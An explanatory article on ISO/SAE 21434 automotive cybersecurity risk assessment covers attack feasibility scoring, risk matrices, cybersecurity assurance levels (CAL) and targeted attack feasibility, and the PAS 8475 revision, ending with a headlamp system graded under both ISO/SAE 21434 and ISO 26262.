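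Attacks on the same component can differ in both impact category and impact level. In *In-depth exploration on ISO/SAE 21434 and its correlations with existing standards*, Costantino, De Vincenzi and Matteucci rated two attacks on an electric window. They rated the operational impact as moderate for an attack that stops the window from moving, and the safety impact as severe for an attack that disables the sensor meant to stop the window closing on someone's hand.

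The safety levels match the severity classes because engineers must derive safety ratings from Part 3 of ISO 26262, the only document that ISO/SAE 21434 lists as a normative reference. A safety team and a security team should therefore agree on how badly a given crash would hurt people, whether a fault or an attacker caused it.

Part 3 of ISO 26262 also contains exposure and controllability classes, but ISO/SAE 21434 uses only injury severity in its example criteria for safety impact. It likewise defines risk in terms of attack feasibility and impact, with no separate term for exposure or controllability.

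It makes sense to leave exposure out, because a random fault may occur in a car park, but an attacker with a remote connection can wait until the car is on a motorway. The case for leaving out controllability is less clear. An attacker might disable the warning light or the steering assistance that the driver would need, so an estimate based on ordinary faults could be too optimistic. But if drivers could easily cope with an attack, a rating based only on the worst injury would exaggerate the danger.

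Some methods do include controllability. EVITA, a European research project that predates the standard, used it whenever an attack could affect safety. *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Benyahya, Collen and colleagues, 2025) describes two later proposals, TARA+ and THARA, that also add it, but criticizes TARA+ for assuming a driver who can intervene, which rules out the most highly automated vehicles.

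The standard sets no weights for combining the four categories. Benyahya and colleagues say it has a formula that counts safety and financial impact ten times as much as the other two, but *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* states that the standard excludes such weightings. Lautenbach and colleagues, who followed the drafting, report that an earlier draft required a single impact rating and a later draft dropped the requirement.

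Combining the impact categories into one rating can hide the worst one. Lautenbach and colleagues consider an attack that makes a truck's speed limiter slow it down unnecessarily. They score impacts as 0, 1, 10 or 100, and add the fleet owner's losses as a fifth category. The attack scores 100 for operation, because the truck might become unusable, but only 1 for safety and 10 for the fleet owner. Safety and the fleet owner's losses each have a weight of 10, so the weighted total is 210 out of a possible 2,300, or about 0.09. They rate this overall impact as major, although the operational impact has the highest possible score.

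### Attack paths

An attack path is the set of deliberate actions an attacker could take to bring about a threat scenario. Engineers can identify attack paths from the top down, by breaking the attacker's aim into smaller steps in a diagram called an attack tree, or from the bottom up, by starting with a known vulnerability and asking where it could lead.

One attack path for the forged braking command might begin with the car's mobile data connection. The attacker breaks into the modem, gets past the gateway that protects the internal network, and sends the command. On another path, the attacker plugs a device into the diagnostic port inside the car.

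Engineers rate the feasibility of each attack path as very low, low, medium or high. If several paths lead to the same threat scenario, the standard's example gives the scenario the highest rating among them. An attacker needs only one way in, so making the modem harder to attack doesn't lower the scenario's rating if the diagnostic port is the easier route.

Attack steps that must all succeed need a different rule. EVITA rates the combination by its least feasible step. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues, 2023) instead adds up the effort of the steps. In its example, an attacker must obtain a password file and find a guessable password in it, and the combined effort is high enough to make the feasibility low. Adding seems a fairer way to rate a long chain of moderately difficult steps, since EVITA's rule treats the chain as no harder than its hardest step.

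### Scoring the attacker's effort

The standard gives three example methods for rating an attack path, and they sometimes give different ratings. The most detailed is the attack-potential method, which derives from ISO/IEC 18045, a standard for evaluating the security of IT products. Engineers give points for five kinds of effort. The values below are those listed by Unger and colleagues and by Breier and Hou.

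| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day: 0; up to 1 week: 1; up to 1 month: 4; up to 6 months: 17; more than 6 months: 19 |
| Specialist expertise | Layman: 0; proficient: 3; expert: 6; multiple experts: 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public: 0; restricted: 3; confidential: 7; strictly confidential: 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0; easy: 1; moderate: 4; difficult or none: 10 |
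| Equipment | Standard: 0; specialised: 4; bespoke: 7; multiple bespoke: 9 |

Elapsed time includes finding the vulnerability as well as developing and using the attack. The window of opportunity covers both the kind of access the attacker needs and how long it lasts. More points mean more effort, so a high total means low feasibility:

- 0 to 13 points: high
- 14 to 19 points: medium
- 20 to 24 points: low
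- 25 points or more: very low

Suppose the path through the modem would take an expert (6 points) three weeks (4), using restricted documents (3) and specialised equipment (4), with an easy window of opportunity (1). The total is 18, so the feasibility is medium.

If the team thinks the attack would take five weeks instead of three, elapsed time scores 17 rather than 4. The total becomes 31 and the feasibility rating drops to very low, skipping a level. The 13-point jump between "up to a month" and "up to six months" is wider than the medium and low bands combined.

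The feasibility rating also depends on the assumed attacker, so engineers need to decide which attacker they have in mind before they add up the points. Breier and Hou give the window of opportunity 0 points for a researcher who buys a spare control unit and studies it in a laboratory, and 10 for a thief who would have to remove the unit from someone else's car and put it back unnoticed. If the other four factors total 15, the researcher's attack has medium feasibility and the thief's has very low feasibility.

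Companies and researchers can adapt the method, but changing one part may make another unsuitable. *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* leaves out elapsed time, on the grounds that most camera attacks exploit characteristics of the hardware, but keeps the same bands for the total. Removing a factor can lower an attack's total but never raise it, so some attacks may look more feasible than under the full method.

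### The CVSS formula and the attack vector

The second method uses part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams in many industries use to rate software vulnerabilities. Engineers calculate an exploitability score, E, by multiplying four numbers and a constant:

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

V stands for the attack vector, C for attack complexity, P for the privileges the attacker needs beforehand and U for whether another person must do something, such as open a file. A larger number always means an easier attack.

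| Metric | Hardest case | Easiest case |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (V) | Physical: 0.20 | Network: 0.85 |
| Attack complexity (C) | High: 0.44 | Low: 0.77 |
| Privileges required (P) | High: 0.27 | None: 0.85 |
| User interaction (U) | Required: 0.62 | None: 0.85 |

An attack through the diagnostic port that is complex but needs no privileges and no help from anyone else scores 8.22 × 0.20 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.52. Scores up to 1.05 mean very low feasibility, and successively higher bands mean low, medium and high. If the attacker could carry out the same attack over a network, V would be 0.85 instead of 0.20 and the score would rise to about 2.22.

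A physical attack always falls in the lowest band under this formula. Breier and Hou calculate that its E value reaches at most 0.91, even when the other three metrics take the values that make an attack easiest. The maximum is 2.52 for a local attack, 2.84 for an adjacent attack and 3.89 for a network attack.

The third method uses the attack vector alone. Network access gives high feasibility, adjacent access (such as being within Bluetooth range) gives medium, local access to the device's software gives low, and physical access gives very low. This method takes seconds and requires few design details, so it is useful early on. Lautenbach and colleagues propose a similar first pass with only two ratings, high for remote attacks and low for physical ones. Engineers can then return to the threats with the highest risk values and rate them properly.

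The drawback of this quick approach is that the quality of the protection does not affect the rating. Breier and Hou compare an unprotected debugging port that exposes a key shared by a whole fleet with a key inside a specially evaluated security chip. Attacking either one requires physical access, so both get very low feasibility ratings under the vector method and CVSS. The attack-potential method can give them different ratings.

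### The risk matrix

Engineers combine the impact of the damage scenario with the feasibility of the threat scenario to get a risk value. Merola, Bernardeschi and Lami (2024), in *A Risk Assessment Framework Based on Fuzzy Logic for Automotive Systems*, reproduce the example matrix from the standard:

| Attack feasibility | Negligible impact | Moderate impact | Major impact | Severe impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
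| Very low | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Medium | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| High | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The forged braking command could cause a fatal crash, so its impact is severe. With medium feasibility, the risk value is 4. The risk value would be 2 with the five-week estimate, which made the feasibility very low.

For severe and major impacts, each step up in feasibility adds one to the risk value, much as each step in a HARA rating usually changes the ASIL by one level. This isn't true of moderate and negligible impacts. If the impact is negligible, the risk value is 1 however feasible the attack is. A threat with severe impact always has a risk value of at least 2 under this matrix, so it can't qualify for the lighter treatment that the standard allows at the lowest value.

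Engineers can use another matrix or a formula instead. The matrix in HEAVENS 2.0 gives the same or a higher value in every cell. For instance, a severe impact with very low feasibility gets a 3 instead of a 2. A customer who receives a risk value from a supplier therefore needs to know which matrix produced it.

Merola and colleagues criticise such scales as too coarse. Attack-potential totals of 14 and 19 both mean medium feasibility, while 19 and 20 fall into different bands. They propose fuzzy logic, which lets a rating belong partly to one level and partly to the next, and they calculate risk on a continuous scale. On an example from the standard, their results agreed with the ordinary method but also showed whether the risk was closer to the level above or below. The extra detail helps with borderline cases, but it can't make the original estimates of time or expertise more accurate.

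None of the three feasibility methods measures whether anyone wants to attack. EVITA considered motives such as money, reputation as a hacker and a faster journey through traffic, but used them to identify threats, not to score feasibility.

### Avoiding, reducing, sharing or retaining a risk

Once they have a risk value, engineers choose one or more of four treatments:

- **Avoid** the risk by removing its source. A carmaker could leave out the remote function through which an attacker might reach the brakes.
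- **Reduce** it by adding security controls, such as a check that each braking message comes from a genuine sender.
- **Share** it through a contract or insurance.
- **Retain** it, which means accepting it without further measures.

If the engineers decide to reduce a risk, they write a cybersecurity goal and may attach a CAL to it. If they share the risk, or retain it based on certain assumptions, they write a cybersecurity claim instead. According to Lautenbach and colleagues, a claim explains why the risk is acceptable and when someone must reconsider that decision. For example, a team might accept a risk because the attacker would have to open the dashboard, and state that it must reconsider if anyone finds a wireless route.

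Security controls usually lower attack feasibility and leave impact unchanged. Checking the sender makes a braking command harder to forge, but a forged command that gets through is just as dangerous. Engineers would have to change what the brakes can do to lower the impact, perhaps by limiting the force of automatic braking. Insurance changes neither rating because it can pay for a crash but doesn't make the attack harder or the injuries less severe.

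Costantino and colleagues criticise the standard for not specifying which risk values call for which treatment. This flexibility makes sense for products as different as a window motor and a steering system. However, two companies could complete every step of a TARA and find the same risk in the same kind of component, and one could accept it while the other spent money on reducing it. Lautenbach and colleagues suggest that values of 1 and 2 are acceptable in most cases, but they leave the limit to each project.

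### How a risk value changes after sale

The attack-potential method measures how much effort an attack would take given what attackers know at the time of the rating, so a car's risk value can rise years after sale even if nobody has altered the car. The first person to attack a chip may need weeks or months to study it. Breier and Hou explain that once that person publishes the procedure, others need only the instructions and the same equipment.

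In the braking example, suppose the team originally expected the attack to take five weeks, which gave a total of 31 and a risk value of 2. Someone then publishes the vulnerability and a program that exploits it from an ordinary laptop. A proficient attacker could now succeed within a week, using public information and standard equipment. The new total is 1 + 3 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 5, so feasibility becomes high and the risk value rises to 5.

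Breier and Hou tested how much such assumptions matter for four kinds of attack on unprotected hardware. They varied whether the attacker was the first to try the method or a follower, and how easily the attacker could reach the component. The feasibility rating changed for three of the four attacks. One of these, which uses electromagnetic pulses to disrupt a chip while it checks its software, could get any of the four ratings. If its impact was major, its risk value ranged from 1 to 4.

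Publishing attack instructions has less effect on ratings under the other two methods. A physical attack remains physical after someone posts instructions online, so its attack-vector and CVSS ratings both stay very low. They would change if someone found a remote route to the same component. A company that relies on these ratings could miss a sharp drop in the effort an attack requires.

Smartcard evaluators deal with this problem by rating the effort of discovering an attack separately from the effort of repeating it on another device. Breier and Hou note that ISO/SAE 21434 does not make this distinction. A carmaker that did make it could see in advance which of its ratings were low mainly because nobody had yet published the attack method.

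The standard requires companies to continue monitoring after sale. If this monitoring turns up evidence against a claim that a company relied on to accept a risk, the company can repeat the affected part of the TARA and choose a different treatment, such as a software update that closes the attack path and brings the feasibility back down.

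## How a cybersecurity assurance level is set and what it changes

The example scheme in Annex E of ISO/SAE 21434 has four cybersecurity assurance levels (CALs), from CAL 1, the least rigorous, to CAL 4. Once the threat analysis has shown which threats a cybersecurity goal must counter, engineers look up the goal's CAL in a grid of impact against attack vector, which does not include attack feasibility.

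### The Annex E grid

| Impact | Physical | Local | Adjacent | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | CAL 2 | CAL 3 | CAL 4 | CAL 4 |
| Major | CAL 1 | CAL 2 | CAL 3 | CAL 4 |
| Moderate | CAL 1 | CAL 1 | CAL 2 | CAL 3 |

The forged braking command has severe impact. If an attacker can send it through the car's mobile data connection, the attack vector is network and the goal of preventing it gets CAL 4. If the attacker could send it only through a device plugged into the diagnostic port, the attack vector would be physical and the goal would get CAL 2.

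A sum rule reproduces this table, much as one does for ASILs. Moderate, major and severe impact count as 1, 2 and 3, and physical, local, adjacent and network access count as 0, 1, 2 and 3. The CAL is the sum of the two numbers minus 1, except that a result of 0 becomes CAL 1 and a result of 5 becomes CAL 4.

Each CAL fills three of the twelve cells, whereas in the ASIL table only one combination gives ASIL D. In a car with a permanent internet connection, every threat of major or severe impact that an attacker can carry out over the network gets CAL 4. A carmaker with many such threats could end up with the top level on most of its goals, and the scheme would then do little to help it decide where to focus its effort.

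The grid also closely resembles the risk matrix. One of the standard's three example methods rates feasibility by attack vector alone, and with that method the risk value equals the CAL in ten of the twelve cells. The exceptions are a severe network attack, with a risk value of 5 and CAL 4, and a moderate local attack, with a risk value of 2 and CAL 1. But when engineers rate feasibility by the time, skill and equipment an attack would take, two network attacks with the same impact can have very different risk values and still have the same CAL.

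### Why feasibility was left out

In the braking example, the risk value rose from 2 to 5 after someone published a way to exploit the vulnerability. The CAL stayed at 4 because the attacker would still come in over the network and the crash would be just as severe. The committee gained this stability by basing the CAL on attack vector instead of feasibility.

A level that sets the rigour of development has to stay constant during development. A carmaker can respond to a new attack technique with a software update, but it can hardly repeat four years of design reviews or renegotiate completed supplier contracts. A 2020 article in Semiconductor Engineering describes CALs as constant "at least in an ideal case". The software vendor itemis explains in a 2026 glossary entry, *CAL (Cybersecurity Assurance Level)*, that the attack vector depends on the vehicle's architecture, whereas attack feasibility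 can change with every new vulnerability.

Leaving feasibility out also avoids a circular argument. Strong encryption makes an attack less feasible. If lower feasibility meant a lower CAL, engineers would test the encryption less thoroughly because they had already assumed it worked. The rule that a HARA must ignore planned safety mechanisms guards against the same mistake.

The attack vector can still change, for example when an owner plugs a cheap wireless adapter into the diagnostic port or a carmaker adds a remote function late in the project. In *Updates on Activities in PWI 8475 CAL/TAF PAS, & PWI 8477 V&V*, Krzeszewski (2024) says that the level should be stable and that any necessary update should go through change management, the formal procedure for altering an agreed design. Krzeszewski is co-convener of the joint ISO and SAE working group responsible for the standard.

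Breier and Hou object that the vector captures almost nothing about attacks on the hardware itself. Most of these begin with physical access, so the grid gives them the lowest level in each row. Suppose an attacker buys a spare control unit, opens it and extracts a secret key that the manufacturer puts in every car of that model. If the impact is major, the physical vector gives CAL 1, even though the attacker can now use the key against other people's cars. A careful team could treat the later use of the key as a network attack and arrive at a higher CAL, but it would have to notice that the extraction makes the later attack possible.

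Breier and Hou would instead ask whether the attack's result extends beyond the unit in the attacker's hands, or defeats a check that other protections depend on, such as the one that stops a control unit from running altered software. The answer determines what evidence engineers need to claim that the hardware resists attack. A recorded argument may be enough, or they may need an evaluation summary or test results that they can inspect. The stolen fleet key would require test results even at CAL 1. Breier and Hou offer this as a refinement for hardware attacks and would keep CALs for everything else.

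They also examined ten published attacks on automotive components. Seven involved a debugging, programming, start-up, diagnostic or update mechanism, and four involved an attack on a cryptographic computation. The sample is too small to show how common such attacks are, but it shows that researchers have repeatedly broken into components through routes that have the lowest levels in the grid.

### Why the scheme stayed informative

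ISO/SAE marked the CAL annex as informative in the draft that went to ballot in February 2020. Later that year, the Semiconductor Engineering article, part of a blog series by the chip-verification company OneSpin Solutions, reported that this could change before publication and that CALs were "apparently" controversial within the committee and still under debate. The annex remained informative in the published standard.

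The article does not explain what the members disagreed about. It describes CALs as allowing engineers to omit certain activities or do them less rigorously, which would have been a strong reason for caution. To make such a scheme binding, the committee would have had to agree on what each kind of company could leave out at each level. Wooderson now rules out that reading of CALs, insisting that every requirement of the standard applies at every level.

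Lack of time may have mattered too. Work on the concept had begun only a few years earlier, in 2017 according to Krzeszewski or 2016 according to Wooderson. Krzeszewski reports that in the same period the committee postponed targeted attack feasibility (TAF) because there was not enough time to develop it, and removed an annex on verification and validation because it had too little content.

### Three levels instead of four

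In late 2022 the working group began a separate document on CAL and TAF, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, with members from fourteen countries. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", has a limited life. Wooderson says it lasts three years, with one possible three-year extension, while Lightman, co-chair of the project group, says it lasts two years, renewable for up to four.

The revision reduces the scheme to three levels: CAL 1 (basic), CAL 2 (intermediate) and CAL 3 (advanced). Engineers still start from impact and attack vector. A customer who asks for "CAL 3" in a contract needs to name the document as well, because CAL 3 is the second-highest level in the 2021 annex and the highest in the revision.

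Lightman says engineers can use the level to decide which activities to carry out, how deeply to perform them, how formal the work should be, and how independent the people who check it should be. Wooderson groups the choice of methods and the extent of their use under breadth and depth. He illustrates them with the draft's examples for the standard's requirement that engineers specify how they will integrate and verify a component.

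For breadth, the draft lists eleven kinds of verification. Some are ordinary engineering tests, such as checking a component against its requirements, testing its interfaces and measuring how much memory and processing time it uses. Others are more specialised, such as penetration testing, fuzz testing, mathematical proofs about a hardware design, and mutation testing, in which engineers plant small errors in a program to see whether their tests catch them.

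For depth, the draft refers to four ways of deriving test cases. Suppose a control unit should accept diagnostic messages of up to 64 bytes. A tester who works only from the requirement might send one ordinary message and check the reply. A tester who uses equivalence classes sorts messages into groups that the software should treat alike, such as acceptable, empty and too long, and tries one from each. Boundary value analysis adds messages of exactly 64 and 65 bytes, where programmers often miscount. In error guessing, the tester draws on experience and might send a 60-byte message whose header gives its length as 20 bytes, because software that relies on the header may read or write the wrong part of its memory.

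The tables in the draft give examples of what to do at each level, and a company can do more than its CAL calls for. The tables leave more to judgement than the method tables in ISO 26262 do. In December 2024 the group had not yet settled its examples of how test cases should vary with the CAL.

### Which parts of the standard scale

A CAL affects only part of the work that ISO/SAE 21434 requires. The table shows which clauses it affects and which it does not, as Krzeszewski presented them in December 2024. He did not place clause 7, which covers dividing responsibilities between customer and supplier, in either group. The clause subjects in the table come from ISO/SAE.

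| Clause | Subject | Does the work scale with the CAL? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Cybersecurity management across the company | No |
| 6 | Cybersecurity management of a project | Only the independence of the assessment |
| 8 | Continual activities, such as managing vulnerabilities | No |
| 9 | Concept | Some requirements, but not the TARA |
| 10 | Product development | Yes |
| 11 | Validation of the item in the vehicle | Yes |
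| 12 | Production | No |
| 13 | Operations and maintenance | No |
| 14 | End of support and decommissioning | No |
| 15 | TARA methods | No |

The threat analysis cannot scale with the CAL because engineers need its results to determine the CAL. If they analysed threats less carefully for components they assumed were unimportant, they would be less likely to discover that an assumption was wrong. Company-wide management cannot scale with the CAL either, because it has to serve every project, whatever the levels of the project's goals. Monitoring after sale is also poorly suited to scaling, since researchers may find a serious vulnerability in a component that the team rated CAL 1.

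The work that scales with the assurance level takes place between the threat analysis and the start of production. Engineers at this stage write detailed requirements, design and build the component, test it, and validate the finished item in a vehicle. They can choose among many methods, and more checking usually costs more.

### Separation from outside networks

The group also wants to let engineers consider other stable factors, provided they justify doing so. Krzeszewski's examples include how deep a component lies in the architecture, how accessible it is, what environment it operates in and how separate it is from outside networks. He illustrates separation with three components of the same car, assuming that an attacker can use every connection in the diagram.

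The radio for communicating with other vehicles and roadside equipment has the least separation. It connects to other high-risk control units with direct internet access, so Krzeszewski gives it the highest "static risk", the risk that follows from the architecture. The immobilizer, which stops a thief from starting the engine, has a lower static risk. It is behind a secure gateway but still receives data from another network, such as the sensor network. The sensor that detects whether someone is in the passenger seat is also behind the gateway and has the lowest static risk of the three.

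A team cannot easily make these distinctions with the 2021 grid. An attacker on the internet could in principle reach all three components, so the team might reasonably rate them all as exposed to network attack. If a false reading from the seat sensor could stop an airbag from inflating, the impact would be severe and the sensor would get CAL 4, the same as the radio. If the team also counted separation, it could justify a lower level for the sensor and put more effort into the radio.

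However, a gateway is itself a security control. If engineers lower the CAL of everything behind it, they are relying on the gateway before anyone has built or tested it, and a single flaw in it could expose all the components they had checked less thoroughly. They would at least need to develop the gateway to the highest level that any of those components would have had without it. In December 2024, Krzeszewski listed the effect of isolation on the CAL among the group's open items.

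### Targeted attack feasibility

According to Krzeszewski, the need for TAF arises at the end of a TARA, once the team has decided to reduce a risk. Someone then has to specify how strong the countermeasures should be and judge whether the finished ones are strong enough. TAF gives the customer and supplier a scale for doing this. TAF 1 requires countermeasures to reduce attack feasibility to medium, TAF 2 to low and TAF 3 to very low.

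Engineers set a TAF for each threat scenario whose risk they have decided to reduce. The forged braking command had a risk value of 4 at medium feasibility. If the carmaker will accept a risk value of no more than 2, feasibility must be very low under the example risk matrix, so the target is TAF 3. A carmaker willing to accept a value of 3 could ask for TAF 2.

In Lightman's example of a component behind a secure gateway, the modest target of TAF 1 makes sense if the customer relies on the gateway for the rest of the protection. But a supplier cannot judge whether TAF 1 is enough without seeing the customer's architecture, so the customer remains responsible for that judgment. If the supplier later sells the same component to a carmaker that has no gateway, TAF 1 may be too weak.

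The two companies also have to rate feasibility by the same method, and better protection has to change the result. Under the attack-vector method, a network attack has high feasibility however good the encryption is, so a supplier could not reach even TAF 1 without removing the network connection. A method that scores the attacker's effort works better, but its results can change after someone publishes an attack, so a supplier that met TAF 3 at delivery might no longer meet it five years later.

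A single scale would force strength and rigour to rise together, which they often shouldn't. If a network attack on Lightman's component could cause severe harm, the 2021 grid would give the goal CAL 4. The supplier would then build a fairly modest control and check it with the greatest rigour. The fleet-wide key inside a control unit might need the reverse. It could get TAF 3 because one successful attack would expose every car, but only CAL 1 or 2 because the attacker must first get hold of a unit. The supplier would then have to build very strong resistance but might not test it enough to confirm it. Breier and Hou's evidence levels would help, since they determine whether the supplier may document that it has met the target or must show it by testing.

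TAF is less mature than CAL, and in 2024 the group was still considering other names for it, including "required attack feasibility" and "necessary attack feasibility".

### Who carries out the assessment

A cybersecurity assessment is a judgment of the cybersecurity of the item or component. In an example in the draft of PAS 8475, the CAL determines what the assessment covers. It also determines how independent someone must be to review the decision on whether to hold an assessment. Wooderson goes further than the draft and proposes that the CAL also determine how independent the assessor must be. He models his proposal on ISO 26262, and the table compares the two.

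| What the company must arrange | ISO 26262 | Wooderson's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| No assessment required | ASIL A | CAL 1 |
| Assessment recommended, by someone who did not create the work | ASIL B | (no equivalent) |
| Assessment required, by someone outside the team who reports to a different direct superior | ASIL C | CAL 2 |
| Assessment required, by someone independent of the department in management, resources and release authority | ASIL D | CAL 3 |

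The proposal would give CALs a consequence that auditors can easily check. They can see from an organisation chart whether the assessor reports to the head of the department that built the component, whereas they would find it hard to establish whether a team tested deeply enough for CAL 3. The rule would also mean much the same at a carmaker and a chip company, though a firm with a dozen employees might have to hire an outsider to comply.

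The scheme is weakest at CAL 1. A team that wrongly assigns the lowest level to a goal whose violation would be dangerous would also avoid the assessment in which an outsider might have noticed the mistake. Wooderson's table covers only the assessment, so the scheme would also need a fixed rule for whoever reviews the TARA and the choice of CAL, like the one ISO 26262 has for reviewers of the HARA.

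### One level for carmakers and chip designers

Wooderson regards writing a single definition of how a CAL scales the work as an open challenge, because the companies in the supply chain make such different things. Measuring how much memory a program uses may be irrelevant to a firm that designs circuits, and some of the methods for deriving test cases assume that the product is software. If the committee defines the levels precisely, parts of the definition will not apply to many of the companies that have to use it, but with a general definition, a carmaker and a chip supplier may both claim CAL 3 without knowing what the other has done.

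He suggests CAL profiles for five kinds of product: complete items, electronic control units, software, hardware and licensed chip designs. Each profile would give more specific examples of breadth and depth. Companies at the same tier could agree on a profile, so a software supplier would know what each carmaker expected at CAL 2 without negotiating it with every customer. Someone would still have to decide whether CAL 2 for software gives as much confidence as CAL 2 for hardware, because a control unit needs both.

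Chipmakers often develop a part before they know which car it will go into. Krzeszewski reported that, as of December 2024, the CAL material did not cover this situation or the use of off-the-shelf components. The group had agreed, however, that TAF could apply to a component developed without a particular vehicle in mind. A chipmaker might therefore have been able to advertise how strong its protection was before it had any agreed way of stating a CAL.

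Wooderson also asks whether CALs should be linked to independent evaluation under SESIP (Security Evaluation Standard for IoT Platforms), which evaluators already use for secure microcontrollers and external memories. A laboratory outside the company examines the product. Customers can compare results from accredited laboratories, and countries can recognise one another's evaluations. Companies can also share the cost, because the supplier of a control unit can build on an existing evaluation of the microcontroller inside it.

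Besides the usual complaints about cost and delay, Wooderson lists the need to protect trade secrets that a laboratory might see. The savings from reusing an evaluation are also limited, because an evaluation of a microcontroller provides little assurance about a control unit whose designers have left one of the microcontroller's security features switched off.

Wooderson would connect the two systems by mapping each CAL profile to a SESIP profile for the same kind of product. His diagram has SESIP profiles for microcontrollers and secure memories, and question marks for software, control units and complete items. GlobalPlatform, the industry association that maintains SESIP, has since announced in slides for a 2026 panel that a profile for automotive control units exists. It also asked the panel, which included Wooderson and Lightman, whether component profiles would be workable, whether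 products should carry a CAL and a SESIP rating together, and whether the car industry needs certification at all. GlobalPlatform has an interest in wider use of SESIP, but it presented these as open questions.

### Where the revision stands

The document is well behind schedule. In December 2024, Krzeszewski expected the ballot to open in July 2025 and publication to follow in October. A year later, Wooderson reported that the group was still preparing for the ballot and expected publication in the first quarter of 2026. DIN, the German standards institute, lists ISO's draft, dated July 2026, and Breier and Hou described the specification in October 2026 as "under publication". As of December 2026, companies can buy a draft, but these sources do not show that the final document has been published.

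The four-level scheme in the 2021 annex therefore remains the published one. A second edition of ISO/SAE 21434 will take longer. Krzeszewski expected its development to begin in 2026, draw on the CAL and TAF work, and last more than three years. On that timetable, the main standard would not include a revised CAL scheme before about 2029.

### Use in industry

Engineers began trying out the four-level scheme soon after its publication. Agrawal and Achuthan (2022), in *Strategy to adopt ISO/SAE 21434 Cyber security assurance level in the organization*, set out a process for determining CALs and fitting them into a company's cybersecurity management system. They applied it to a rear-view camera, using a threat model to identify possible attacks. The resulting CAL guides the rigour of design, development and verification.

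*Implementation of Automotive Cybersecurity Assurance Level* (Ghosh and Khader Batcha, January 2026) presents a similar method for vehicle components, with a case study that uses CALs to set priorities and allocate resources. It still uses four levels, although the drafters had moved to three by the end of 2024. It also discusses how to determine the correct CAL from test results, which fits poorly with the committee's intention that engineers should set the level in the concept phase, before there is anything to test. A poor test result may be a good reason to improve a component, but it doesn't change the harm an attack could do or the access an attacker needs.

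Costantino and colleagues list sixteen documents that a supplier could deliver to show conformity with ISO/SAE 21434, and propose that the CAL determine which of them are mandatory. They base this on the car industry's approval process for mechanical parts, which has five levels of required documentation. Suppliers already know that process well, so the idea might be easy to adopt, but a higher CAL could then come to mean more documents instead of better testing.

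These papers show that engineers can apply the scheme, but they don't show that many companies do. The most direct statement about adoption is from itemis, which wrote in August 2026 that carmakers increasingly specify CALs in their requirements and in cybersecurity agreements with suppliers, who then have to demonstrate the corresponding rigour. Itemis gives no figures and names no carmakers, and it sells tools to companies that do this work. Type-approval records would not show how widely CALs are used either, because UN Regulation No. 155 does not require them.

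## A headlamp system graded under both standards

Annex H of ISO/SAE 21434 uses a headlamp system as a worked example, and engineers can grade the same system under ISO 26262. The system turns the lamps on and off when the driver uses the switch. It also changes from high beam to low beam when a camera detects an oncoming vehicle. Ratings below without a named source are illustrative.

The driver's request goes to a body control unit, which passes it to the power switch that feeds the lamps. The request travels over a CAN bus, the wiring that control units share to communicate. A gateway connects this bus to the diagnostic connector and to a navigation unit with cellular and Bluetooth links. Marques and colleagues place all three interfaces outside the item's boundary, but an attacker can still use them to reach the lamps.

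### The lamps fail on a dark road

The hazardous event is a total loss of light at 80 km/h on an unlit country road. The car could leave the road and hit a tree, which could kill the driver, so the severity is S3.

Exposure depends on how much time the car spends at speed on unlit roads. For lamps that go out at night, Kugler Maag recommends measuring exposure by duration, and it gives 400 hours as a common assumption for a passenger car's yearly operating time. E3 covers 1 to 10 per cent of operating time, or 4 to 40 hours a year. Driving 30 hours a year in those conditions is therefore E3.

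Controllability is harder to judge. A driver who takes one second to react and then brakes hard from 80 km/h needs a little under 60 metres to stop. The lamps lit much of that stretch before they failed, so most drivers could probably stop safely on a straight road, but some would run off a bend. The C2 rating assumes that 90 to 99 per cent of drivers would avoid a crash, which only tests with drivers could confirm.

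The digits add up to 8, which gives ASIL B. AUTOSAR's *Safety Use Case Example* (2025) assigns the same level to a total loss of low beam, but doesn't list the three ratings. AUTOSAR is a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that writes common software specifications. The example treats a winding, unlit rural road as the most critical situation, and does not consider the loss of a single lamp directly hazardous.

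Dantas and Nigam (2022) arrive at a higher level in *Automating Safety and Security Co-Design through Semantically-Rich Architecture Patterns*. They rate the failure of ISO/SAE's headlamps as S3, E3 and C3, which gives ASIL C. When they encode the same hazard for their software, they enter E4, which would make it ASIL D.

Exposure can also differ between markets. If a carmaker sells mainly in a northern country where drivers spend 60 hours a year on unlit roads, the share is 15 per cent. Exposure becomes E4 and the illustrative rating rises to ASIL C.

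### An attacker switches the lamps off

In the Annex H damage scenario, which Merola and colleagues reproduce, the headlamps go out during night driving at medium speed and the vehicle hits a narrow object such as a tree. The asset is the integrity of the message that requests light. The impact is severe because the crash could be fatal.

Merola and colleagues report that ISO/SAE 21434 lets engineers consider controllability and exposure as well as severity, if they justify doing so. Merola and colleagues average severity and controllability. With S3 and C2, the average would be 2.5, which their fuzzy method counts as half major and half severe. The ratings below use severity alone.

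On the cellular attack path, the attacker breaks into the navigation unit through its mobile data connection and makes it send forged lamp messages, which the gateway forwards to the power switch. The table gives illustrative attack-potential points for the whole path.

| Factor | Illustrative rating | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to one month | 4 |
| Expertise | Multiple experts, in cellular connections and in vehicle networks | 8 |
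| Knowledge of the item | Confidential: the gateway's filtering rules | 7 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: the attacker can connect from far away but must wait for a night drive | 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised: tools for extracting and analysing the navigation unit's software | 4 |
| Total | Low feasibility | 24 |

Severe impact and low feasibility give a risk value of 3. Severe impact and network access give CAL 4.

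Merola and colleagues get a very different risk value for the same path when they use the CVSS formula. They assume a simple attack that needs no privileges and no one else's help. The score is 3.89, the highest the formula allows, so feasibility is high and the risk value is 5. The CAL is 4 whichever method the team uses.

The points for knowledge are the easiest to challenge. Breier and Hou argue that engineers rating a hardware attack should treat knowledge as public unless attackers need controlled information that they can't recover from a unit of the same type. If someone could buy a second-hand gateway and read out its filtering rules, the 7 points would disappear. The total would fall to 17, which would make feasibility medium and the risk value 4.

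### Changing one fact at a time

Each row of the table changes one fact about the original case. All the ratings are illustrative.

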